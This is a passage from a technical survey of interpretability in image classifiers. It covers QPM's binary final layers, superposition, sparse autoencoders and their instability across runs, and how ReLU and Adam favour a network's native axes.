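In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) simplify the final layer further. Every weight is 0 or 1 and every class has exactly five features, so a class's score is the sum of its five features. They assign features to classes by solving an optimisation problem with binary variables. The objective rewards high correlation between a feature and the classes that receive it, penalises selecting similar features, and favours features that respond to a small region of the image. No two classes may have the same set of five. Solving the problem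 usually takes less than four hours for birds or cars and about eleven for ImageNet. They then train the network further with the assignment frozen.

| Model (ResNet50) | Features in total | Features per class | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| Sparse layer, fixed features | 807 to 1,627 | 5 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
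| SLDD model | 50 | 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

(Q-SENN is a related model in which each weight takes one of three values.) QPM loses 1.5 points on birds, 0.3 on cars and 1.9 on ImageNet, but it allows simple comparisons between classes. Its representations of the Rottweiler and the Doberman share four features, so the choice between them depends only on the feature that differs, which responds to the head. In an example from Norrenbrock and colleagues, the network classifies a Doberman whose head is missing from the picture as a Rottweiler, as expected.

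A frozen layer of this kind also removes the freedom to rotate the features. If the columns of the assignment matrix are linearly independent, which 50 columns over 200 classes can easily be, the logits determine all 50 features exactly. The layer then has no null space, whereas a layer mapping 2,048 features to 200 classes has one of at least 1,848 dimensions. The only remaining freedom is to add the same number to every feature, which is harmless because it shifts all the logits equally. But the same algebra holds for a random assignment of features to classes, so it makes the axes unique without making them meaningful. Their meaning has to come from the choice of assignment and the training that follows.

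The evidence on whether the features are meaningful is indirect, since Norrenbrock and colleagues did not test individual features against human concepts. Instead, for the 25 most similar pairs of bird species, they compared the similarity of the class representations with the similarity of human annotators' descriptions. QPM scored 47.9 percent, the dense network 34.0 and the SLDD model 29.2. They also measured the share of a feature's activation that falls outside the class that activates it most. This was 97.0 percent for QPM and 75.6 percent for PIP-Net, a rival model with many class-specific features. QPM's result rules out class detectors but little else, since pure noise would score about 99.5 percent with 200 classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues think some features are probably polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things.

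### Axes that carry two concepts

Later versions keep the binary layer. *CHiQPM* (2025) also makes the features non-negative with a ReLU, so a feature can count for a class but never against it. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the layer to visual foundation models, large networks that serve as a starting point for many tasks.

Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *MonoQPM*, tested the suspicion about polysemantic features. They merged the bird photographs with car photographs and trained a QPM on the mixture. Birds and cars are unlikely to share a meaningful visual concept, yet the network learned features that respond to certain birds and certain cars. To split such a feature, they collected the images that activate it and recorded which of the network's ReLUs were on for each image. They compressed each pattern to a single number, clustered the numbers, and treated each cluster as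 a separate concept. They then assigned each class only the concept it exhibits. Without labels for the two sources, the method perfectly separated birds from cars in every feature that had mixed them.

They found similar mixing on ordinary data sets, including ImageNet. They measured this by the size of prediction sets, which are lists of classes that contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate. At a rate of 88 percent, splitting the features reduced the average set to 66 percent of its former size. Smaller sets alone would be weak evidence of mixed concepts, because the clusters also give the final layer information that it previously lacked. The mixture of birds and cars is more convincing because the researchers know which of those images do not belong together.

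The design partly causes the mixing. Limiting the number of axes stops the network from giving each class its own detector, but it also leaves fewer axes than there are useful concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues used a simpler version of the splitting procedure to vary the number of concepts per feature in the network trained on birds and cars. Wrong classes received the least support when features averaged about two concepts each.

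## The view that no basis has enough axes

QPM has only 50 features by design, so birds and cars had to share some of them. The fourth view is that ordinary networks face the same shortage. Any basis of a d-dimensional feature space has d axes, so at most d features can each have their own axis. ResNet18 classifies images from a 512-dimensional feature space, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues fitted directions in that space for 660 labelled objects and parts. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, every rotation leaves some of them mixed, whether the rotation is found after training or fixed during it.

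One can fit a direction for any label that the other features help to predict, so the 660 fitted directions do not prove that ResNet18 represents 660 separate features. The argument needs a reason why training would make a network represent more features in a space than the space has dimensions.

### Why rarely active features can share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. The input x is a list of n feature values, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

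h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column W_i of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by its importance I_i.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. When they were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for keeping more features than there are dimensions. The same network without the ReLU never does this.

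The loss explains the difference. For inputs in which a single feature is active, with value 1, it is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)².

The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second measures interference, which occurs when feature i makes feature j look active. Because of the ReLU, a negative overlap between two directions adds nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias b_j also cancels a small positive overlap. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign add to the loss. Interference raises the loss more when several features are active together, but if each feature is independently active in 5 percent of inputs, two given features are both active in only 0.25 percent.

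A d-dimensional space has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d.

### Three features in a plane

Three equally important features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, then h = (1, 0) and the three dot products with h are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which match the feature values exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the result is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature is recovered at half its value. If all three are active with value 1, their directions cancel and all three outputs are 0.

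Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. One alternative is to give one feature its own axis and place the other two in opposite directions along the second axis, which has an expected error of 2p². Another is to drop one feature and always guess its average, which has an expected error of p(1 − p).

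| How often each feature is active | Triangle | One axis and one opposed pair | Two axes, third feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The triangle is the best of the three arrangements when the features are active less than a third of the time. When they are active more often than that, dropping a feature is better.

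No rotation gives each of these features its own axis, because the features stay 120 degrees apart while the axes are 90 degrees apart. Searching for the sparsest rotation also helps little, because the measures of sparsity barely change with the angle. With the three feature directions as the data, the average L1 length varies only between 1.24 and 1.29, and the varimax criterion is 0.25 at every angle. A dictionary of three directions, one per feature, describes each feature with a single coefficient of 1.

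The final layer of a classifier tolerates interference in a similar way. If three classes have features and class weights along these directions, an image of class 1 has the logits 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the right class wins without a ReLU. An ImageNet image has only one label, so classes hardly ever compete for the same image, which is the best case for sharing dimensions. A ResNet18 with 1,000 ImageNet classes has to make its class weights overlap, because its 512 dimensions have room for only 512 perpendicular ones. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 would fit easily, so there the case for superposition has to rest on finer features, such as wheels and windows. (ResNet features are non-negative, so two feature vectors can't be more than 90 degrees apart. The triangle can still form around the average feature vector.)

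The toy network represented features differently when they occurred together. Elhage and colleagues trained it on two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, with all the features in a set active at the same time. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, but the two sets overlapped. If image classifiers do the same, one rotation might separate the features of animals and another the features of buildings, but no single rotation would separate both. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks.

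### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

In the toy network, the researchers know the features. To look for them in a trained network, they use an SAE. It takes an activation vector x of d numbers and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The code z has K entries, called latents, with K typically several times larger than d. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the latents, plus a constant. Training minimises

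‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty that makes most latents zero. A TopK SAE has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Reconstruction alone does not single out any directions. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) describes principal component analysis as the linear autoencoder that loses the least information, but rotating the components among themselves loses no more. With more latents than dimensions, reconstruction can be exact. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so 2d latents can copy x exactly along the axes of any rotation R, using one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative.

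All these copies are equally accurate, so only the sparsity term distinguishes them. For the rotation R, this term is λ times the L1 length of Rx. In the plane with three features, that length averages at least 1.24, but the L1 length of the code is only 1 when the dictionary consists of the three feature directions. The dictionary directions must have a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and three latents also has to learn the three feature directions, because no basis can describe all three vectors with one coefficient each.

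The sparsest description does not always use the right features. Suppose that "car" and "door" have perpendicular directions and always occur together at strength 1. The sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if each has its own latent, but only about 1.41 if a single latent points halfway between them. Minimising the penalty therefore tends to merge the two features into one latent.

### An SAE on an aircraft classifier

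In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied an SAE just before the final layer of a supervised classifier. Sharma built the classifier by fine-tuning ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families. It reached 92.2 percent accuracy on test images. Its last stage produces a 7 × 7 grid with 768 features at each position, and the classifier averages these features across the grid before predicting the family.

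The SAE described each position with 8,192 latents and reproduced 99.78 percent of the variance on test images. This shows little by itself, since 1,536 latents could copy the activations perfectly without being sparse, and Sharma doesn't report how many latents are active at a position.

Sharma collected the 50 test patches that most activated each latent and picked eight latents that seemed to show recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None was clean. One landing-gear latent, for example, also responded to engines, and all its top patches came from Boeing 737s. For three of the eight latents, all 50 patches came from a single aircraft family, and for four others, 78 to 98 percent did. Some of this concentration is expected, since few aircraft have biplane struts, but it also means most of these latents are close to being class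 detectors.

Sharma then tested whether the classifier uses the latents. One test blurred the image where a latent was most active, with blurring a random region of the same image as the control. The other set the latent to zero, with zeroing a random latent as the control.

| Intervention | Drop in true-class logit | Same, random control | Predictions changed (%) | Same, random control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
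| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block of patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0 | 4.5 |
| Zero the latent at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the latent at all positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |

The blurring test shows that these latents respond to parts of the picture that matter for the prediction. It shows little about the latents themselves, because blurring removes everything in the region. The random region used as a control may also contain only sky, so almost any latent that responds to details of the aircraft would beat it.

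Setting a latent to zero is the more direct test, and it had almost no effect. At a single position, the effect is small partly because averaging over the grid divides any change by 49. But even zeroing a latent at every position lowered the true-class logit by only about 0.1 and never changed a prediction. Sharma concludes that the evidence for a class is spread over many latents. The random control is uninformative here, because a latent picked at random from 8,192 is probably zero already.

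Wong and colleagues used sparse final layers and could correct over 30 percent of the mistakes by setting one native feature to zero. Mistakes are often close calls, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an SAE only makes the activations sparse. If the decision depends on many latents at once, a person who can name each one still has to read a long list.

Sharma tested one network with one SAE and picked the eight latents by hand, so the results say little about the other 8,184.

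### SAEs on ImageNet models

Work on supervised ImageNet classifiers began earlier. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of a convolutional network, using 5 billion activation vectors for each SAE. For each layer, Gorton shows one interpretable latent next to the most similar native unit. These examples show what an SAE can find, but not how often it improves on the native axes.

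Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared three kinds of image model: DINOv2, CLIP, and a ResNet trained only on ImageNet. They trained SAEs on the models' final features, with eight times as many latents as features, then trained one linear classifier on the latents and another on the original features. They tested both classifiers on ImageNet and on four other datasets with the same labels but different kinds of pictures.

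| Accuracy (%) | ResNet | ResNet with SAE | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.14 | 78.28 | 83.23 | 83.84 | 79.67 | 81.85 |
| New photographs | 68.61 | 66.38 | 75.00 | 75.46 | 70.16 | 72.54 |
| Sketches | 28.75 | 25.37 | 62.18 | 63.38 | 53.50 | 53.83 |
| Hard photographs | 5.00 | 2.61 | 58.19 | 61.83 | 42.07 | 39.56 |
| Artistic renditions | 27.34 | 23.21 | 75.15 | 66.31 | 57.54 | 55.77 |

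The SAE lowered the ResNet's accuracy on all five collections. Olson and colleagues attribute this to the ResNet's features being specific to ImageNet. The drop also shows that a classifier may make different predictions when it reads SAE latents, a practical drawback that a rotation doesn't have.

The results for DINOv2 and CLIP were mixed. Across the three models, accuracy rose in only five of the twelve comparisons with shifted pictures, although Olson and colleagues describe SAE features as improving generalisation to unfamiliar pictures. The gains probably do not come only from giving the linear classifier more inputs, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original features.

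Olson and colleagues also compared SAE latents with native units. They noted which ImageNet classes activate a latent and found the smallest category in the WordNet hierarchy that contains all of them. They then calculated the latent's coverage, which is the share of that category's classes that activate it. A latent that responds to every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of an equal number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 native units. If native units reached this level as often as SAE latents, about 60 would have done so.

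However, fewer than one latent in a thousand passed. The test may also favour SAEs for a reason unrelated to superposition. A unit can match a narrow category only if it is inactive for most classes. An SAE's sparsity term encourages this, but nothing requires it of DINOv2's native units. A comparison with ICA or a varimax rotation would show whether the larger dictionary improves on a good basis. Olson and colleagues compared against native units and random vectors instead, and Sharma didn't compare against another basis. The closest evidence comes from Liu and Han, whose ICA components were competitive with SAEs in language models.

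Most of these studies name a latent by looking at the patches where it is most active, which can be misleading. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced latent activations in a CLIP transformer to the parts of the image that caused them. One latent, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of floor but depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. They checked the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and found that about 14 percent of those in layer 22 were active away from their cause. Attention moves information across the whole image, so the problem may be smaller in a convolutional network.

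Context can also mislead. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, studied the image encoders of two vision-language models. They had the language model describe each latent twice, once from the five images that activated it most and once from a blank image to which they had added the latent's direction. They then examined the 300 latents whose two descriptions differed most in quality. In InternVL3, one of the two models, the language model described 125 latents that responded to the background as animals when it was given the top images with the active regions highlighted. For example, it described a latent for thin, tangled branches as "bird perched on a branch".

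The blank image avoided this mistake but usually gave worse descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues generated new pictures from each description and measured how reliably they activated the latent more strongly than ordinary pictures did. In Gemma 3, the other model, the AUC was 0.675 for the blank image, 0.791 for the top images and 0.838 for both combined.

### Measuring how much superposition there is

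In the toy network, one can calculate how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. A feature with its own axis scores 1, and a feature in an opposed pair scores 1/2. In the triangle, each feature scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the scores clustered around fractions like these, because the trained network had arranged the features in pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

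*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a flaw in this measure. If two features have their own axes and a third has the direction (0.000001, 0.000001), the third also scores 1, although the network barely represents it. But the paper's formula uses W_i instead of Ŵ_i in the denominator. With the original formula, the third feature scores about 2 × 10⁻¹², so the flaw comes from not scaling W_i to unit length.

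In a trained classifier, the matrix W is unknown, so researchers have to estimate the features first. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates them with SAEs and derives an effective number of features from the latents. It describes this number as a proxy rather than a literal count, because a wider SAE may split a broad feature into several narrow ones, and it's unclear whether this discovers features or creates them. It therefore recommends using the measure for comparisons. This is a problem for the fourth view, which claims that a layer holds more features than dimensions and so needs an absolute count.

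### Different runs find different dictionaries

If a network has a definite set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then found the best one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' latents and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 between the two encoder directions and also between the two decoder directions.

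Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, two runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent.

Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then scored how well the explanation predicted when the latent was active. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent, which scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model uses.

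The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025), cited by Paulo and Belrose, found that a second SAE could break the latents of a first one into more specific parts. A single latent in a small SAE may also correspond to several narrower latents in a larger one. Sometimes a narrow latent replaces a broad one on particular inputs, as when a latent for words that begin with L stays inactive on "lion" because another latent already covers that word. It is therefore hard to say how many features there are, because the count changes with the number of latents the researcher allows.

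Some of the instability comes from how people train SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed more after longer training and less when the SAE had more latents or allowed more of them to be active. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90 percent of latents shared between runs. Choosing a smaller dictionary can make runs agree more, but it loses some of the detail that motivated a large one.

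Paulo and Belrose also tested only language models. Features might be easier to find in an image classifier's last layer, because training on labels may leave fewer of them there. Sharma trained only one SAE, so the aircraft study can't show whether another run would have found the same landing-gear feature.

### When a dictionary can be unique

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two runs must agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs can share the same dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well but still describe an input with different latents. Comparing dictionaries, as Paulo and Belrose did, can therefore miss part of the instability.

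Their remedy is a condition on the dictionary D, adapted from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Take two codes that the SAE actually produces and collect all the latents that are active in either. For every vector z that uses only those latents, the condition requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

with δ well below 1. This means that latents that occur in these combinations must have nearly perpendicular directions. The classical version demands the same of every possible combination, of which there are far too many to check.

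Whether the three directions at 120 degrees satisfy the condition depends on how many features an input can activate. If every input activates one feature, two codes together involve at most two directions, and the condition holds with δ = 0.5. If inputs can activate two features, two codes together can involve all three directions. The condition must then cover the code (1, 1, 1), which gives the zero vector, so it fails for every δ below 1. Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same activation as feature 3 at strength −1, so the right code cannot be determined from the activation alone.

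Nelson and colleagues do allow negative codes in their own SAE, for a different reason. With non-negative codes, a dictionary often needs two opposite directions for one feature, which wastes latents. They report that two versions of their SAE were more stable than standard TopK SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. They also report that the learned dictionaries approximately satisfied the condition. So the disagreement between runs is at least partly due to a fixable flaw in the method.

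Their theory also assumes that no two latents always occur together. Photographs come close to violating this assumption, because a car door nearly always appears with a car. Nelson and colleagues point out that agreement between runs is only a minimum requirement, since they don't assume that the latents mean anything. For example, two SAEs could agree perfectly on a dictionary of class detectors.

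## What makes a network favour its own axes

How far we can rely on the native axes depends on why networks favour them. A random rotation removed most of AlexNet's concept detectors, so something in the network or its training must have aligned them with individual units. If the cause is the ReLU, meaningful axes should be more common in layers with ReLUs than in layers without them. If the cause is the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, two networks with the same architecture could differ in their axes because they were trained differently. The data and the task may also contribute, in which case unrelated networks might share some axes.

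### Functions that act on each coordinate

Most activation functions, including the ReLU, act on each coordinate separately, so they treat the native axes differently from other directions. When an architecture singles out a basis in this way, Elhage and colleagues call it a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they say that a privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with its axes but does not guarantee that they will.

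Three activation functions illustrate their caution. Ordinary tanh maps each coordinate to a value between −1 and 1. An isotropic version, tanh(‖x‖)x/‖x‖, applies tanh to the vector's length and keeps its direction. The table gives the angle between a vector and the nearest axis before and after each function.

| Input | Before | After ReLU | After ordinary tanh | After isotropic tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
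| (2, 0) | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| (2, 1) | 26.6° | 26.6° | 38.3° | 26.6° |
| (2, −1) | 26.6° | 0° | 38.3° | 26.6° |

ReLU and ordinary tanh privilege the same basis, but ReLU moves one of these vectors onto an axis while tanh moves two of them away from it. Training also changes the weights that feed into the function, so the table alone is not enough to predict where the features end up.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect of a ReLU region by region. The signs of K inputs divide the space into 2ᴷ regions. With three units, the ReLU leaves one region unchanged, sends one to zero, and flattens three onto planes and three onto single axes.

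Each unit is active alone in only one region. With two units, these regions cover half the plane, so the ReLU often maps even random inputs onto an axis. With ten units, they are 10 of 1,024 regions, and with 512 units their share is negligible. In a wide layer, a ReLU will therefore almost never isolate a single unit unless training or the data concentrates the inputs in particular regions.

### Rotating the activation function

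If activation functions attract features to the axes, a function built around other directions should attract them there instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with a function that, apart from a correction term, is

σ(x) = Σ_i tanh(max(0, x·b_i)) b_i,

where the b_i are unit vectors. If they are the native axes and their opposites, σ is the ordinary tanh. Rotating them all gives a tanh that acts along rotated axes.

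Bird used this function in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and rebuild the image from it. Bird trained them on MNIST and CIFAR images using gradient descent with momentum, Gaussian starting weights, and no normalisation or regularisation, so the activation function was the only part of the set-up intended to single out directions. In the simplest networks, no activation function came before the layer Bird measured, so any alignment there had to come from the learned weights.

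Bird rotates a narrow cone through the plane spanned by two of the directions b_i and records the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. If the activations cluster around the chosen directions, the share peaks whenever the cone points along one of them.

In a network with 24 units, these peaks appeared after training but not before. In a network with ten units, Bird repeated the measurement with the native axes and random directions and found almost no signal for either. The activations had instead aligned with the activation function's new directions, so the native axes have no special status of their own in these networks.

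The experiments also confirm that a privileged direction can repel features. Bird built some functions around a simplex, a set of n + 1 evenly spread directions in n-dimensional space. Activations lay away from these directions in the small networks but close to them in the large ones. Bird offers no firm explanation for the difference.

The evidence that these directions have meanings is much weaker. Bird picked a few by hand in a CIFAR network and compared how they responded to different classes. One direction's response to ships and aeroplanes was the opposite of its response to most animals, which Bird interprets as a contrast between sea or sky and woodland. Other directions showed no such variation.

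### Removing the preferred directions

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, trained autoencoders with either ordinary tanh or an isotropic tanh, which has no preferred directions, and designed the rest of the network to favour none either. The two functions give the same output along the native axes and differ only in other directions.

Activations tended to collect in discrete clusters arranged symmetrically around the axes with ordinary tanh, but tended to stay spread out with isotropic tanh. A comparison within the leaky ReLU family gave a similar result. Standard leaky ReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Preliminary results also linked the clusters to higher reconstruction error, which is evidence against the idea that the images require them.

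Both experiments used autoencoders because a classifier's outputs have one coordinate per class, and Bird wanted to exclude this as another possible source of preferred axes. However, neither experiment measures how strong the effect is in an image classifier.

Isotropic activation functions also allow free rotation of hidden layers. They satisfy f(Rx) = R f(x) for every rotation or reflection R, and *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (Bird, 2026) uses this property to simplify the connections between layers. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as W = RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. Because R and Qᵀ can pass through the activation functions on either side, the neighbouring layers can absorb them. This leaves only Λ, which connects each unit to at most one unit in the next layer.

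Bird tested this on classifiers trained on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, with hidden layers of 100 units. Rewriting a layer in this form changed the outputs by less than 0.001 percent, which is consistent with rounding error. With ReLUs, only reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors would have preserved the outputs.

The construction that produces the one-to-one connections works for any weight matrix, including a random one, so obtaining them is not a discovery about the network. Whoever interprets an isotropic network has to choose the axes, and Bird suggests doing so with independent component analysis.

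### Gradient descent, Adam and rotation

An isotropic network can still acquire preferred axes during training if the optimiser depends on the coordinates. Let θ be the parameters, g the gradient of the loss, and η the step size. Rotating the parameters by Q also rotates the gradient, which becomes Qg. One step of gradient descent from the rotated start is therefore

Qθ − ηQg = Q(θ − ηg),

the rotated version of the original step. By induction, the two runs stay rotated copies of each other throughout training.

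Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each coordinate (ignoring a tiny constant), and

Qθ − η sign(Qg) ≠ Q(θ − η sign(g))

for most rotations. Suppose g = (3, 1). Adam's first step is −η(1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the gradient is (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again steps by −η(1, 1), but turning this step back gives −η(1.41, 0). In the original coordinates, the second parameter no longer moves at all.

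Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied a matrix that a model stores as a product, W = UVᵀ. Replacing U with UQ and V with VQ, where Q is any orthogonal matrix, leaves W unchanged. A classifier's logits can be written in the same form, where each row of U holds the features of one input and each row of V holds the weights for one class. The difference is that a deep network computes its features instead of storing them as free parameters.

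Singh's main task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from so few measurements that many matrices fit the data perfectly. The optimiser then determines which of them the model learns. Singh compared nine optimisers, each at its best step size, by their recovery error, which is the distance between the learned matrix and the true one, relative to the size of the true one.

Four of the nine optimizers commute with the rotation: gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo, and scalar-Adam (Adam with a single shared scaling factor). Their errors were at most 0.313 on every run. The other five, including Adam, apply a nonlinear operation to individual coordinates, and their errors were at least 0.337. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 as the step size varied by a factor of 100.

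Adam's dependence on the axes does not explain all of its higher error. Singh also tested a version that shares the scaling within each row, which makes it commute with the rotation but lets different rows take different step sizes. This closed only about 30 percent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Shampoo also commutes with rotation, but with one fixed setting it did worse than Adam at four of five problem sizes.

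The same dependence appears in transformers. An attention head uses its query and key weights only through their product, so rotating both together leaves the head's function unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such rotations. With Adam, the two networks in each pair diverged at the first step, and their query-key products ended 56 percent apart. With gradient descent or scalar-Adam, they remained indistinguishable.

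A general rotation of the coordinates changes how Adam trains a network, but reordering them or flipping their signs does not. The native axes therefore have a special role in training with Adam. Singh's results do not establish that any feature aligns with these axes.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) gives some evidence that the native axes also suit Adam. Randomly rotating a transformer's parameters made training with Adam worse, and the harm grew as the rotations mixed more of the network, from single layers to all the parameters at once. One restricted type, output-wise rotation, did no harm. The native axes may still be a poor basis for interpretation, even if they help optimisation.

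### Large coordinates in the residual stream

De Varda and colleagues found a slight preference for native axes in the transformer residual stream. No activation function acts on single coordinates there, so the optimiser may explain this preference. Some of these coordinates are also far larger than the rest. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Elhage and others proposed in 2023 that optimiser choices produce these outlier dimensions.

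Later comparisons support the proposal. They measure excess kurtosis, which here is high when a few coordinates dominate the others. *S2D* (2026), a paper on compressing neural networks, cites work in which excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed much lower with stochastic gradient descent. It also cites a study in which changing the basis removed the outliers without reducing performance.

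The most direct test is in *From Attention to Activation* (2024), which introduces OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages, so that Adam's rescaling no longer acts along the native axes. In transformers trained this way, kurtosis fell sharply and the outlier activations effectively disappeared. This is good evidence that Adam's rescaling helps to create the outliers.

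However, an outlier coordinate that is large for nearly every input is not a concept detector, because its size carries little information about any particular input. Outliers can also distort tests for meaningful axes. Suppose that one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation 100 times that of the others. After a random rotation, that coordinate accounts for about 93 percent of the variance on a typical axis and hides whatever else the axis represents. The native axes would then score better than rotated ones even if the other 767 had no meaning, so researchers should equalise the scales before rotating.

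For image classifiers, Adam is unlikely to be the main explanation, because AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet are usually trained using gradient descent with momentum, which commutes with rotation. The drop in detectors that Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet therefore points to the ReLUs or another operation that acts on single coordinates.

### What the data and the task can contribute

Images and labels contain no information about which unit is which. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution that rotation does not change, and the activation functions and optimiser commute with rotations, then a training run is as likely to end with features Q f(x) as with f(x), for any rotation Q. In that case, the network's own axes are on average no better than random ones, whatever the data or the task.

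This argument also applies to class labels, because a linear layer separates the features from the outputs. The labels can determine how the classes are arranged relative to one another in feature space, but not how that arrangement is oriented relative to the units. Data and labels can create meaningful directions, but aligning those directions with the axes requires something that acts on individual coordinates.

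Klindt and colleagues describe one way the data and the ReLU could act together. If many inputs fall in a region where only one unit is active, that unit must represent them alone. They predicted that such units would be easier to interpret, and tested this in an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They measured a unit's interpretability by the average similarity between the five images that activate it most, computed with another image network. They measured shared activity by correlating each unit's response with the average response of the other units.

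Units whose activity followed the rest of the layer less closely scored higher. This fits the prediction, but it is only a correlation in one layer and has another plausible explanation. A unit that responds to overall contrast will tend to be active together with many others, and its top images may have little else in common.

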